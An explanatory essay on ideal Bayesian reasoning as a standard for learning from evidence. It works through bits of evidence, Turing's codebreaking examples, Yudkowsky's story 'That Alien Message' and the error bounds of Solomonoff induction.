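# The ideal Bayesian reasoner as a benchmark: how much can be inferred from little evidence

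## What an ideal Bayesian reasoner is and how evidence is counted

An ideal Bayesian reasoner, or *ideal updater*, is an imaginary reasoner that assigns a probability to every hypothesis it can express and correctly revises those probabilities by Bayes' theorem each time it observes something. Bayes' theorem is a rule for combining what a reasoner believed beforehand with what it has just seen. No person or machine works this way, because the calculations would be far too long, but philosophers and statisticians use the idea as a standard for judging how well real reasoners learn.

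In 2008 the writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message*, on the site Read the Sequences, that even Einstein made very poor use of his observations by the standard of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. He also claimed that a Bayesian superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Whether that is plausible depends a good deal on how much any observer, however intelligent, could learn from a few frames. Part of the answer is mathematical and requires little more than odds and powers of two.

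### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of one fifth is odds of 1 to 4. In this form Bayes' theorem is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The odds before the evidence come from the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before that evidence came in. The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) also gives a version for two rival hypotheses, which multiplies the ratio of their prior probabilities by the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under each. When there are many hypotheses, this version can be used to compare them two at a time.

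Turing (2015) illustrated the rule with invented death statistics in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades. In the example, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4. Two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of the men who die of other causes. If a man died in bed, the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3, which raises the odds to 2 to 3, a little worse than even. Turing then added that the man's father died of heart failure (a likelihood ratio of 2.4) and that his bedroom was on the ground floor (a ratio of 10). The three ratios multiply to 64, so the final odds are 16 to 1 in favor of heart failure.

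Codebreakers had thousands of such ratios to multiply, so they used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A *bit of evidence* doubles the odds, so *n* bits multiply the odds by 2 to the power *n*. Turing's three clues provide about 1.4, 1.3 and 3.3 bits, a total of six, which multiplies the odds by 64. His wartime colleague I. J. Good wrote in *Weight of Evidence* that the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence give the final log-odds. The codebreakers' own unit was the deciban, about a third of a bit. Good thought this was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

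### Finding one hypothesis among 100 million

The *hypothesis space* is the set of hypotheses to which a reasoner gives nonzero probability. Suppose it holds 100 million hypotheses, all equally likely at the start, and exactly one is true. The table shows how evidence for the true hypothesis changes its probability.

| Bits of evidence | Odds for the true hypothesis | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
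| 0 | 1 to 99,999,999 | 0.000001% |
| 10 | 1 to about 98,000 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 1 to 95 | 1% |
| 27 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 30 | 11 to 1 | 91% |
| 34 | 172 to 1 | 99.4% |

The probability passes one half at about 27 bits of evidence, since 2 to the power 27 is roughly 134 million. Yudkowsky uses the same figure to explain Einstein's confidence in general relativity in *Einstein's Arrogance*, also on Read the Sequences. He points out that a test with a one-in-a-million rate of false positives provides only 20 bits and would leave about a hundred wrong candidates along with the right one.

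Most of the evidence in the table is needed to single out the hypothesis from the alternatives. Seven more bits then take it from slightly more likely than not to nearly certain. Yudkowsky concludes that a reasoner needs a large amount of evidence just to single out the right hypothesis, and that calling the process a hunch does not reduce the amount needed. This seems right for anyone who wants to do it reliably. A guess needs no evidence, but here it would be right only once in 100 million tries.

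Evidence close to twenty-seven bits is common in everyday life. In *Strong evidence is common*, Mark Xu gives the example of telling someone his name. The prior odds that a stranger is called Mark Xu are at best one to a million, but after hearing him say it, the listener would happily bet at 20 to 1 that the same name is on his driving licence. One short sentence has therefore provided a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits.

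### The limit on one binary observation

To see how quickly bits of evidence can come in, take the smallest possible observation, a single digit that is either 1 or 0. Suppose that hypotheses with total probability *p* predict "1" with certainty, and that the rest, with total probability 1 − *p*, predict "0".

By the reasoner's own lights the digit will be 1 with probability *p*, and in that case every hypothesis that predicted 0 drops out, a share of 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* the digit will be 0, and the share *p* drops out. The expected share eliminated is therefore

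*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The expected share also equals ½ − 2(*p* − ½)². The squared term is never negative, so the share cannot exceed one half, and it reaches one half only when the hypotheses split evenly. A hypothesis that gives each outcome only a probability, say 70% to "1", fits the same formula if we divide the hypothesis's own probability 70 to 30 between two sub-hypotheses with definite predictions.

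This is the theoretical limit that Yudkowsky states in *That Alien Message*. It applies to the expected share of probability eliminated, and a single digit can eliminate more. If hypotheses with a thousandth of the probability predict 1, the rest predict 0, and a 1 appears, that digit eliminates 99.9% of the probability and provides about ten bits of evidence. But the reasoner should expect that to happen only once in a thousand times. In the other 999 cases, it eliminates a thousandth of the probability and learns almost nothing, so the expected share eliminated is about 0.2%.

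Two guessing games that lecturers use to teach information theory show that a less likely outcome gives more information. In the first, which appears in slides from the University of Liège, one player thinks of a number from 0 to 63 and the other asks yes-or-no questions that each cut the remaining numbers in half. Each answer gives one bit, and six questions always find the number. In the second, one player hides a submarine on one of 64 squares and the other fires at one square per turn. The course slides *ORIE 4742* describe a game with 48 misses before the hit. The first miss gives 0.02 bits, and the first 32 misses together give one bit. The hit on the 49th shot, which had a chance of one in sixteen, gives four bits. The 49 shots total six bits, the same as the six questions, because both games identify one of 64 possibilities and 64 is 2 to the power 6.

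A player who can choose the questions will therefore look for ones where yes and no are about equally likely. *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) notes that a known procedure gives the best sequence of questions for any set of starting probabilities, though the questions may be arbitrarily complex. Someone watching a camera feed, by contrast, must take whatever observations arrive.

The limit is also very loose. An image of a million black-or-white pixels is a million binary observations, so it can convey at most a million bits, while 27 bits are enough to single out one hypothesis in 100 million. Yudkowsky thinks people who hear that inference has a bound tend to assume the bound is near the amounts they are used to, and he sees no reason why it should be. His point is mathematically correct, but it leaves open how many of the million pixels are relevant to the question.

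### Why a large file may hold little evidence

Adding a second copy of a photograph to a file doubles its size but adds no information. Yudkowsky's list of limits includes the general rule that a redundant message cannot carry more information than its compressed version. Suppose that, in Turing's example, a second clerk copies the entry "died in bed" from the first clerk's register. Once the first entry is known, the copy is equally probable whether or not heart failure was the cause of death. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it adds zero bits, not another 1.4 bits. Turing stated explicitly that one may multiply the ratios only if the clues are independent of one another, both among the men who died of heart failure and among those who did not. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph seldom meet this kind of condition.

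Data can be free of redundancy and still be mostly irrelevant to the question. Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one third of the time. A six has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of loading, and any other face has a ratio of 4/5. If the die is loaded, the average throw yields about 0.12 bits of evidence for that hypothesis. Recording which face of a fair die came up takes about 2.6 bits, but nearly all of that record is irrelevant here, because it makes no difference whether a throw was a two or a five. Collecting 27 bits of evidence would take about 230 throws, and recording them would take almost 600 bits. For this sort of reason, Good distinguishes information about a subject, such as Queen Anne, from evidence about a hypothesis, such as that she is dead.

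Chance can also mislead an ideal reasoner. Three sixes in a row from a fair die give three bits of evidence that the die is loaded, so the reasoner moves its odds the wrong way. However, the expected weight of evidence in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative, a result that Good credits to Turing.

The hardest barrier arises when two hypotheses give the same probability to everything observed, which philosophers call *underdetermination*. Turing's paper gives an example in which three messages in a new kind of cipher each have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th. Turing guessed that the prior probability of a fixed rule requiring this was about one in 5 million. The chance of three such coincidences among random letters is one in 676³, or about one in 309 million, so the odds favor the rule by roughly 60 to 1. He then called his own argument "to some extent fallacious" because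 he had considered only two possibilities. For instance, V and G might have been fixed for that day only, which would fit the three messages equally well.

Suppose all three messages were sent on one day. "Always VG" and "VG today" then both predict them with certainty, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as two steps: set to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up the rest by a common factor. Two hypotheses that both survive therefore keep the ratio they had before. A thousand more messages from the same day would not change that ratio, and a more brilliant codebreaker could not change it either, but one message from the following day might settle the question. Until then, any preference between the two must come from the prior, which may favour one of them, perhaps for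 its simplicity.

A better reasoner can sometimes distinguish two hypotheses that seemed to make the same predictions, by noticing a neglected detail of the data that is slightly more probable under one of them. Yudkowsky counts a bit as useless only if its correlation with the quantity of interest is *exactly* zero across the worlds the reasoner thinks probable. Much of the disagreement about what an ideal updater could infer from a video is about how often such faint correlations exist and how much can be learned from them.

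### Three sources of advantage

Two reasoners can see the same data and end up far apart, and it helps to know why.

Two ideal reasoners with the same evidence may reach different conclusions because they started with different priors. If a reasoner starts with 100 million equally likely hypotheses, 15 bits of evidence for the true one still leave its odds at about 1 to 3,000. If the reasoner had already narrowed the field to a thousand, the same 15 bits would raise the odds to 33 to 1. Often that narrower prior comes from earlier evidence, as when a trained physicist looks at a new experiment. The range of hypotheses matters too, because one with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. This is why Turing warned codebreakers to keep in mind "other theories not yet suggested". Bayes' theorem does not say which prior to begin with, and Bayesians disagree about whether anything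 does. One proposal, Solomonoff induction, admits every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express.

Reasoners also differ in how much of the evidence they waste. Someone who overlooks the ground-floor bedroom in Turing's example loses 3.3 bits and ends with odds of 1.6 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Weak evidence is probably the easiest to overlook. In Good's example, a throw other than a six counts about one deciban against loading, which is about the smallest amount of evidence he thought people could perceive. Those throws are the only evidence a fair die can provide that it is fair, so a gambler who ignores each one will never accumulate that evidence.

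A reasoner may have a sound prior and enough evidence but still be unable to do the calculation. Turing observed that, unless the intercepted traffic is very small, the whole of it would in theory make one key almost certain and all the others virtually impossible, but that trying to work out those probabilities directly "would obviously not be a practical method". An ideal updater never has this problem because it is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of every hypothesis at once. Skipper and Bjerring's *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* reports wide agreement that this assumption causes trouble for theories of *bounded reasoners*, those with limited time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Einstein, who in 1915 rightly grew more confident in general relativity after deriving from it an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known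 about for at least fifty years. He had no new data, but had worked out a consequence of the theory that an ideal updater would already have known.

In real reasoners these causes are hard to separate. A wider hypothesis space takes more computation because the reasoner has to check each extra hypothesis against the data, and a person who never thought of the right theory may only have lacked the time to search for it. The distinction still matters because more thinking can recover a key that the traffic already determines, but it can't supply evidence that is missing from the traffic.

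The later cases test three things to different degrees: how much evidence a reasoner wastes, how wide its hypothesis space is, and how well it searches that space. A laboratory task in which the experimenter announces the possible hypotheses and their starting odds mostly tests the first. A message from an unknown sender, or an invented world with unfamiliar laws, tests the other two much more. Yudkowsky's falling apple tests all three.

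## The alien transmission: recovering physics from a few frames

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, published on 22 May 2008, is a short story with an argument in the middle. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand, rather than one in a million, could be an Einstein. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to change in brightness, and over the following decades people use the changes to work out much of the physics of another universe. The text on Read the Sequences gives enough numbers to check many of the steps. The YouTube channel Rational Animations released an animated adaptation on 7 September 2024.

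### From flickering stars to a grid

One star changes every 1.005 seconds, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. Light from different stars takes different numbers of years to reach Earth, so the changes must have happened at very different dates to appear so evenly spaced. The sequence looks less even from telescopes in high orbit, which suggests that somebody aimed it at Earth. Nothing in known physics could do this, so the scientists in the story think it quite plausible that the signal comes from outside their universe. This gives them a reason to consider laws of physics unlike their own before decoding anything.

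They find no pattern in the positions of the stars, so most of them concentrate on the sequence of bright and dim, treating it as bits. Of the first 16 bits, 12 are bright, which is weak evidence of a pattern, since a fair coin gives a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time. But the second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only 7 places, and the third differs from the second in only 9, while random groups would differ in about 16. The chance of random bits matching this well both times is about one in 95,000. Even if people tried every group length up to 32, the chance that any length would match this well by luck is at most about one in 3,000. So after 96 bits, or about a minute and a half, they can be fairly confident that the signal comes in units of 32 bits and that the sender has not compressed it, because compression removes this kind of repetition.

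Some 8-bit patterns also appear more often than others, but only among those that begin at the start of a unit or a multiple of eight bits after it. Each unit therefore seems to consist of four 8-bit entries.

The seven differing bits allow a rough estimate of how much of the signal is repetition. Suppose each bit copies the corresponding bit of the previous unit, except that it flips with probability 7/32, independently of all the others. The average information in one received bit is then

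−(7/32) log₂(7/32) − (25/32) log₂(25/32) ≈ 0.76 bits

so about a quarter of what arrives is redundant. This is only an illustration, since one pair of units is a tiny sample and the flips would hardly be independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because someone who understood the signal better could predict more of it.

At bit 16,385 the signal begins to repeat itself approximately. Since 16,384 is 32 × 512, this suggests that 512 units of 32 bits form a row and that a second row has begun. The timing in the story fits, since a row takes about four hours and 34 minutes and people notice the repetition after five hours, when some 48 units of the second row have arrived. Unit 513 differs from unit 1 in 6 of its 32 bits, so a unit resembles the one above it as well as the one beside it, as one would expect of cells in a two-dimensional grid. Everyone first thinks of a picture, with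 four color values per cell instead of the three a human camera would record.

### Why the scientists look beyond an ordinary picture

In a flat picture on a symmetrical grid, the average difference between two cells should depend only on the straight-line distance between them, √(*h*² + *v*²), where *h* and *v* are the horizontal and vertical separations. Neighbors side by side should then differ as much as neighbors one above the other. In the transmission, fewer bits change on average between horizontal neighbors. (The very first cell goes the other way, with seven changes to the side and six below, but one cell is poor evidence about an average.)

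This shows that the two directions are not interchangeable, but it doesn't show that the scene has extra dimensions. A camera whose rows and columns are spaced differently would produce the same asymmetry. So would an ordinary landscape photograph, where colors tend to change more slowly along the horizon than from the ground to the sky. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how his scientists rule these possibilities out.

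The scientists make firmer progress on the 8-bit entries. Each can take 256 values, and they look for a way to read these as whole numbers that makes neighboring cells as similar as possible. The best scheme runs from −64 to 191. It is highly regular, though not the one a human programmer would try first, and it continues to work on bits that arrive after they have chosen it. There are so many ways to match 256 patterns to 256 numbers that specifying an arbitrary one takes about 1,684 bits, and a search through all of them might well find one that fits the early data by luck. A regular scheme that also fits later data is much more likely to be the sender's own. If it is, each entry is a quantity that varies gradually across the grid.

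Other researchers study which cells help predict others. Sometimes a cell's neighbors provide all the information about it that more distant cells could, in which case statisticians say the neighbors *screen off* the rest. The four "color" values affect these relationships, so they must represent more than the color of a surface.

The stars stop flickering after 256 rows, for a total of 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte. At 1.005 seconds per bit, the message takes 49 days to arrive, in line with the month and a half in the story. By the rough estimate above, about 3.2 million of those bits are new information.

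### Two theories and a test on unseen rows

Years later, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, much as a photograph is a flat projection of three-dimensional objects. Three of the five dimensions would behave differently from the other two. The other theory treats the grid as the starting state of a *cellular automaton*, a grid whose cells all change step by step under a fixed rule that depends on their neighbors. The senders would then have transmitted something like a program. People have devised rules that behave interestingly, but even when run on the largest computers, these rules have not yet produced anything anyone can decode.

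With four million bits and a planet full of clever people, somebody will always find a complicated formula that fits. To guard against this, teachers in the story periodically take brilliant students who have never seen the detailed sequence and show them only the first 32 rows, an eighth of the grid. The students build a model, and their teachers check how well it predicts the other 224 rows. A formula that only fit accidents in the first 32 rows would predict the rest badly. People easily adjust a hypothesis to fit data they have already seen, often without noticing. An ideal updater would not need this test, because it gives every hypothesis a probability before it sees any data and can't adjust the hypothesis afterwards.

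One natural way to score a model is to count the bits needed to write down the 224 rows with its help. Without a model, it takes 3,670,016 bits. A crude rule that each cell will probably resemble its neighbor would reduce this to about 2.8 million, if the earlier estimate is right, even though the rule contains no theory of what the grid depicts. A model of five-dimensional objects would have to get clearly below that figure to earn much credit.

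In the story, students rediscover both theories and nobody finds a better one. The students have presumably grown up hearing about both, so their agreement is perhaps less impressive than it looks. More importantly, unseen rows from the same grid cannot distinguish between two theories that predict them about equally well. The scientists need a new kind of observation to do that.

### What each new frame adds

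Ten years after the first grid, the stars start to flicker again. The first 128 bits (four cells, received in just over two minutes) make it clear that the new grid fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space. It looks nothing like the next state expected under any of the leading cellular automata.

Four cells can be enough. Suppose the projection theory gives each new bit the earlier figure of 25/32 as its probability of matching the old one, and a rival theory gives it 1/2. If the projection theory is right, each received bit provides on average 0.24 bits of evidence for it, so 128 of them provide about 31 bits, which multiplies the odds by two billion. Automata that predict the next grid exactly are even easier to rule out, because one wrong bit in a noise-free transmission refutes an exact prediction. However, this eliminates only the automata that people had thought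 of. Some other automaton could presumably imitate the five-dimensional physics, and the new grid would be no evidence against it.

How much a frame can reveal about motion depends on how many frames came before it. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are an object's positions in successive frames, and time is measured in intervals between frames, the physicists can calculate the following.

| Grid | New quantity | Result in the story |
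|---|---|---|
| First | position, *x*₁ | two surviving theories |
| Second | velocity, *x*₂ − *x*₁ | some objects move, and the leading automata fail |
| Third | acceleration, *x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁ | a major revision of the equations |
| Fourth | rate of change of acceleration, *x*₄ − 3*x*₃ + 3*x*₂ − *x*₁ | little change |
| Fifth to seventh | further checks | almost exactly as predicted |

The physicists had already tried to guess the forces from the first grid alone, by asking what would hold the objects in balance if none were moving. The answers seemed contrived, and most physicists suspected the objects were moving. Once the second grid confirms this, many people propose equations. Some fit that grid very precisely, but only after the fact. One group deliberately looks at just its first 32 rows, writes down equations that seem elegant, and finds they also predict the other 224 rows well.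 These equations become the dominant guess, although they are too incomplete to describe a whole universe.

The physicists' beliefs also have to change when the third grid arrives. In Newtonian mechanics, a force determines how an object accelerates, but two positions give only an average velocity, not whether the velocity is changing. Before the third grid, the physicists' beliefs about acceleration rested mostly on which equations looked elegant. The fourth grid, which could have forced another revision, instead suggests that third derivatives are unimportant, so positions and velocities at one moment are enough to predict what happens next.

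By the seventh grid the senders have transmitted about 29 million bits, or 3.7 megabytes. Most of the learning has come from the first three grids, as expected when people can largely predict the later ones. At ten years per frame, roughly another hundred thousand frames go by before the senders explain how to reply, and in that time humanity learns little more than the sign for "rock". One reader who commented on the story thought this damaged the moral. Yudkowsky writes that even after millennia of frames, people do not fully know the physics of the other universe. In his story, then, a few frames are enough to infer the geometry and an approximate law of motion, but not the rest of the physics or the senders' biology. The senders later turn out to think much more slowly than the humans, who eventually outwit them.

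### What the story takes for granted

Yudkowsky wrote both the puzzle and its solution, and there is no actual set of grids for anyone to try, so the success of his physicists is not evidence that real ones would succeed. We can still ask whether each step is plausible given how much help the story provides.

Some of that help comes from the format. The transmission is regular, uncompressed and noise-free, and every cell is the same size. The scientists find the 32-bit units and the 512-cell rows entirely through repetition, which good compression would have removed. If the same frames were compressed or encrypted, they could contain just as much information and look like a long series of coin tosses. The interval between frames also helps, because objects move only slightly from one grid to the next and the physicists can tell which object is which.

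The story also gives people a lot of time to think. Nearly all of Earth's brainpower turns to the first grid, and the next one doesn't arrive for ten years, which allows about 75 seconds of planet-wide effort per bit. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, distinguishes between the most that anyone could infer from some data and what a reasoner can actually compute from them. It accepts that the first may be large, but argues that learning happens in steps, each of which depends on what the reasoner already knows, and that calling a reasoner superintelligent does not let it skip them. A reader's comment below the essay makes a similar point about the story, in which a whole civilization near the top of human ability spends decades on a prediction problem of a few megabytes. The cellular automata illustrate the difference, since an ideal updater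 would know from the start what each one produces, while people still don't know what some of them would produce because running them takes so long.

The scientists' existing knowledge is perhaps their most important help. Several commenters on the story objected that the scientists don't work from the grids alone, since they also have thousands of years of science and a physical world to compare the grids with. Yudkowsky anticipates part of this objection by arguing that even people who had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would think of the idea, because their mathematicians would have invented vector spaces and projections. They would also have invented calculus, if only to solve optimization problems, and he points out that Riemann worked out his geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

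This answer is reasonable but limited. Mathematics does supply hypotheses that nobody has yet needed, but Riemann was generalizing from the geometry of curved surfaces, which people could see and measure. It is unclear how much mathematics a mind without such experience would invent. The story can't settle the question, because everyone in it has had that experience.

### The moral and the limit it concedes

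Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using his sensory data efficiently. The story supports this only indirectly, because it doesn't show how well Einstein used his data. It compares one physicist with a planet of physicists who have decades to think. If their success is plausible, half a megabyte can reveal far more than one person would learn from it. But one person might learn less because he overlooks evidence or because he runs out of time to work through the possibilities, and only overlooking evidence is obviously a waste of data.

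Yudkowsky accepts that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can learn from finite data, since each new bit can be expected to rule out only so many possibilities. The limit is set by Solomonoff induction with infinite computing power, and he claims that nothing his fictional scientists do comes near it. He would like to say that no one, not even a Bayesian superintelligence, will ever come remotely close to using its sensory information efficiently. He doesn't assert this because he doesn't trust himself to set limits on such a mind, though he says he would bet money on it, but not at very extreme odds.

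## Solomonoff induction: the ideal written as mathematics

The limit that Yudkowsky concedes comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. In 1964 he proposed a way to predict any sequence of bits without first choosing a subject, a list of theories or a set of prior probabilities. In 1978 he published a bound on the method's total error. The proof is short and helps explain why some people expect an ideal reasoner to infer so much from so little data.

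### Every program, weighted by its length

Take a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. It reads its program one bit at a time and prints a string of bits. Now choose the program by tossing a coin for each bit. Most programs made this way print nothing interesting, but every program has some chance of coming up, and a particular program of ten bits has a chance of 2^−10, or one in 1,024. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines the universal probability *M*(*x*) as the chance that the output of such a machine starts with the string *x*. The same quantity can be written as a sum:

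*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^−(length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

If the first 40 bits of a program are enough to print *x*, those 40 bits add one term to the sum, and longer programs that begin with them add no further terms. To predict the next bit, the predictor compares *M* for *x* followed by 1 with *M* for *x* followed by 0.

Solomonoff induction applies Bayes' theorem with a particular prior. Each program starts with a probability proportional to 2^−length, so every extra bit halves the probability. A program either prints the observed bits or doesn't, so a single wrong bit eliminates it.

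Suppose, for illustration, that only four programs exist, with the lengths in the table, and that the data turn out to be 01010.

| Program | Length | At the start | After 01 | After 010 | After 01010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 forever | 2 bits | 71.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: repeat 01 | 4 bits | 17.8% | 61.5% | 88.9% | 100% |
| C: repeat 011 | 5 bits | 8.9% | 30.8% | 0 | 0 |
| D: print 0101, then 1 forever | 7 bits | 2.2% | 7.7% | 11.1% | 0 |

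The first bit eliminates nothing, because all four programs print 0. The second eliminates A, the most probable program at the start, and the third eliminates C. B and D print the same fourth bit, so both remain. B is three bits shorter than D, so it is eight times as probable, and the predictor gives odds of 8 to 1 that the fifth bit will be 0. On a real universal machine, B's probability would never reach 100%, because there are always longer programs that print the same five bits and then do something else.

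Real-world data are usually noisy, but programs that print definite bits can still represent them, because a program can use part of its random input as coin tosses. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, notes that *M* equals, within a constant factor, a weighted mixture of probabilistic processes that includes every computable one. A process with *description length* *K*, the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, has weight 2^−*K* in the mixture.

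### The error bound and why it holds

Call the true process *μ*. At each step, take the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, subtract the true probability, and square the difference. Add these squares over the whole sequence and average over the sequences that *μ* might produce. Solomonoff's result is that

expected total squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × *K*(*μ*), or about 0.35 *K*(*μ*)

apart from a constant that depends on the machine. The sequence can be as long as one likes, and the bound stays the same. The predictor's probabilities must therefore get closer and closer to the true ones, or the errors would add up to more than the bound allows.

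The four programs show where the bound comes from. Suppose B is the true process. The predictor gave the correct bit a probability of 13/45 at the second step, 9/13 at the third, 8/9 at the fifth, and 1 at every other step. These multiply to 8/45, which is B's starting probability. The product cannot fall below this, because B always contributes its full weight to the probability of the data. The predictor can therefore make only a limited number of bad predictions, since each one lowers the product.

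The general proof follows the same route. The mixture gives any string at least 2^−*K*(*μ*) times the probability that *μ* gives it. The probability of a string is a product of the probabilities of its bits, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the expected shortfalls at all the steps add up to at most *K*(*μ*) bits. (The shortfall at one step is the *relative entropy* between the true probabilities and the predicted ones.) A standard inequality then connects it to the squared error. If the true probability of a 1 is *y* and the predictor gives *z*, then

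2(*y* − *z*)² ≤ *y* ln(*y*/*z*) + (1 − *y*) ln((1 − *y*)/(1 − *z*))

The right-hand side is the relative entropy in natural logarithms. Converting *K*(*μ*) from bits to natural logarithms gives the factor ln 2, and dividing by the 2 on the left gives the factor of one half. In the example, the squared errors are 0.506, 0.095 and 0.012. They total 0.61, which is below the bound of half of ln(45/8), or 0.86.

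For a process with a description length of 8,000 bits, about a kilobyte, the bound on total squared error is about 2,770. If the process has no randomness, a predictor that always bets on the more probable bit makes at most 8,000 errors. Whenever it is wrong, it gave the correct bit a probability of at most one half. Each error therefore at least halves the product of the probabilities it gave to the correct bits, and that product cannot fall below 2^-8,000. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives the same limit of one error per bit of description length. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits, and 8,000 errors would be about 0.04% of them.

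### Predicting well without knowing the law

The result is about predicting the next bit and doesn't guarantee that the predictor will identify the true law. Hutter says explicitly that he is mostly interested in prediction and not in identifying a model. Programs B and D made the same predictions for four bits, so which one was right didn't affect the predictor's score over those bits. If two programs always make the same predictions, the shorter one keeps the greater weight, whether or not it describes the world correctly.

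The bound also limits only the total error, not the error of any particular prediction. Hutter works out what the predictor would predict if the sun had risen every day so far. It soon gives the next sunrise a high probability, but the probability it gives to a failure on day *n* is roughly 2^−*K*(*n*), which is larger when *n* has a short description. It therefore gives a failure on day 1,048,576 (2^20) a higher probability than a failure on a typical day around that time. Hutter admits that this looks odd. It does little harm in the long run, because the bound limits how often such lapses can occur and how large they can be, but someone predicting the next frame of a video may care about that one prediction.

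### The cost of the scene and the camera

The figure of 8,000 bits comes from online arguments about Yudkowsky's falling apple. One of his defenders guessed that general relativity or quantum field theory could be written as a program of less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. He considered a few images more than enough data, since they can hold megabytes. Another defender estimated that general relativity would take a few thousand bits of Python, and thought a simulation of it could be written in an afternoon if computing power were unlimited.

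A critic replied that the laws of physics account for little of the program's length. The program has to predict pixels, so besides a law of gravity it needs a *bridge rule*, which says how its physical world produces the observer's data. It must specify that there is a camera, where it is and how it turns light into numbers. It must also specify the scene, including a roughly Earth-sized planet with apples on it. Each extra bit halves a program's prior probability, whether the bit belongs to a law or to a bridge rule. The critic therefore guessed that, after a few frames of a falling apple, most of the probability would lie with worlds whose laws are more complex than Newton's but whose bridge rules are simpler. If the laws of such a world took 300 bits more and its bridge rule 1,000 bits less, its prior probability would be 2 to the power 700 times that of the true world.

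The defender doubted that the bridge rules could be that long. Even a thousand components, each about as complex as Newtonian physics, might fit into a few megabytes, and a megabyte of bridge rules on top of the known laws seemed plausible. The defender could also believe that an ideal reasoner would need a gigabyte of video, but not a terabyte. These figures are rough guesses, since nobody in the exchange measured anything. But they matter to the claim about three frames, because a gigabyte is about 360 times as much data as the frames hold, which is less than three megabytes.

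If the data contain no randomness, a forecaster who knows nothing and gives every bit a probability of one half has a squared error of ¼ per bit, or about 5.5 million over the three frames. The table compares this with the bound for various total description lengths.

| Laws, bridge rule and scene together | Bound on total squared error | As a share of 5.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 bits (the laws alone) | 2,770 | 0.05% |
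| 800,000 bits (100 kilobytes) | 277,000 | 5% |
| 8 million bits (1 megabyte) | 2.8 million | 50% |
| 16 million bits (2 megabytes) | 5.5 million | 100% |

If the total is about two megabytes, the bound allows the predictor to do as badly as the forecaster who knows nothing. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that, in general, Solomonoff induction solves the prediction problem once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the description of the program that generates it. Camera noise complicates the comparison. The description is shorter because it needs to include only the statistics of the noise, not each random speckle, but fewer of the 22 million bits then carry information about the scene.

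A result of Hutter's partly answers the critic. For a sequence of identical photographs, each with a description length of a million bits, the bound on total error allows up to a million errors. That is useless, since anyone who has seen the picture twice expects to see it again. A second bound covers only the errors still to come after *n* observations. It is proportional to the description length of the true process *given what the predictor has already seen*, plus the description length of *n*. After one photograph, the rule "the same again" takes only a few bits to describe, so the bound allows very few further errors. In a video of an apple, the first frame could likewise supply much of the description of the grass and sky, and later frames would then have to add only what is new.

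This helps with predicting later frames more than with discovering physics. Given the first frame, a short program can also encode a non-physical rule, such as copying the last frame and moving the apple down a little. General relativity still takes several thousand bits to specify, and it can become more probable than such a rule only if it saves more bits in predicting the pixels than it adds to the program. Whether it can do so with three frames of an apple depends on what is visible in them.

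### Which machine?

The length of a description depends on the machine that runs it. A law that takes 8,000 bits in one programming language may take far more in another. But the difference is limited, a result called the *invariance theorem*. A program can translate the first language into the second, and if that program is *c* bits long, no description needs to grow by more than *c* bits.

The choice of machine may have little effect on how well the predictor does on the pixels but still determine which theory it favors. A translator of 100,000 bits, about 12 kilobytes, adds at most 35,000 to the error bound, which is very little compared with the 5.5 million in the three-frame example. But the same translator could change the odds between two particular theories by a factor of 2 to the power 100,000.

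The choice of universal machine matters most when there are few data. Leike and Hutter note that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than *m* bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than *m* errors in the first *m* predictions. One can always build a universal machine with no programs shorter than *m* bits, though they call such a choice unnatural. Their most drastic results concern AIXI, an imaginary agent that uses Solomonoff's predictor to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can be so sure that departing from some arbitrary way of behaving leads to zero reward forever that it never tries anything else and never finds out it was wrong. A pure predictor doesn't get stuck in this way, because the data it receives don't depend on its predictions.

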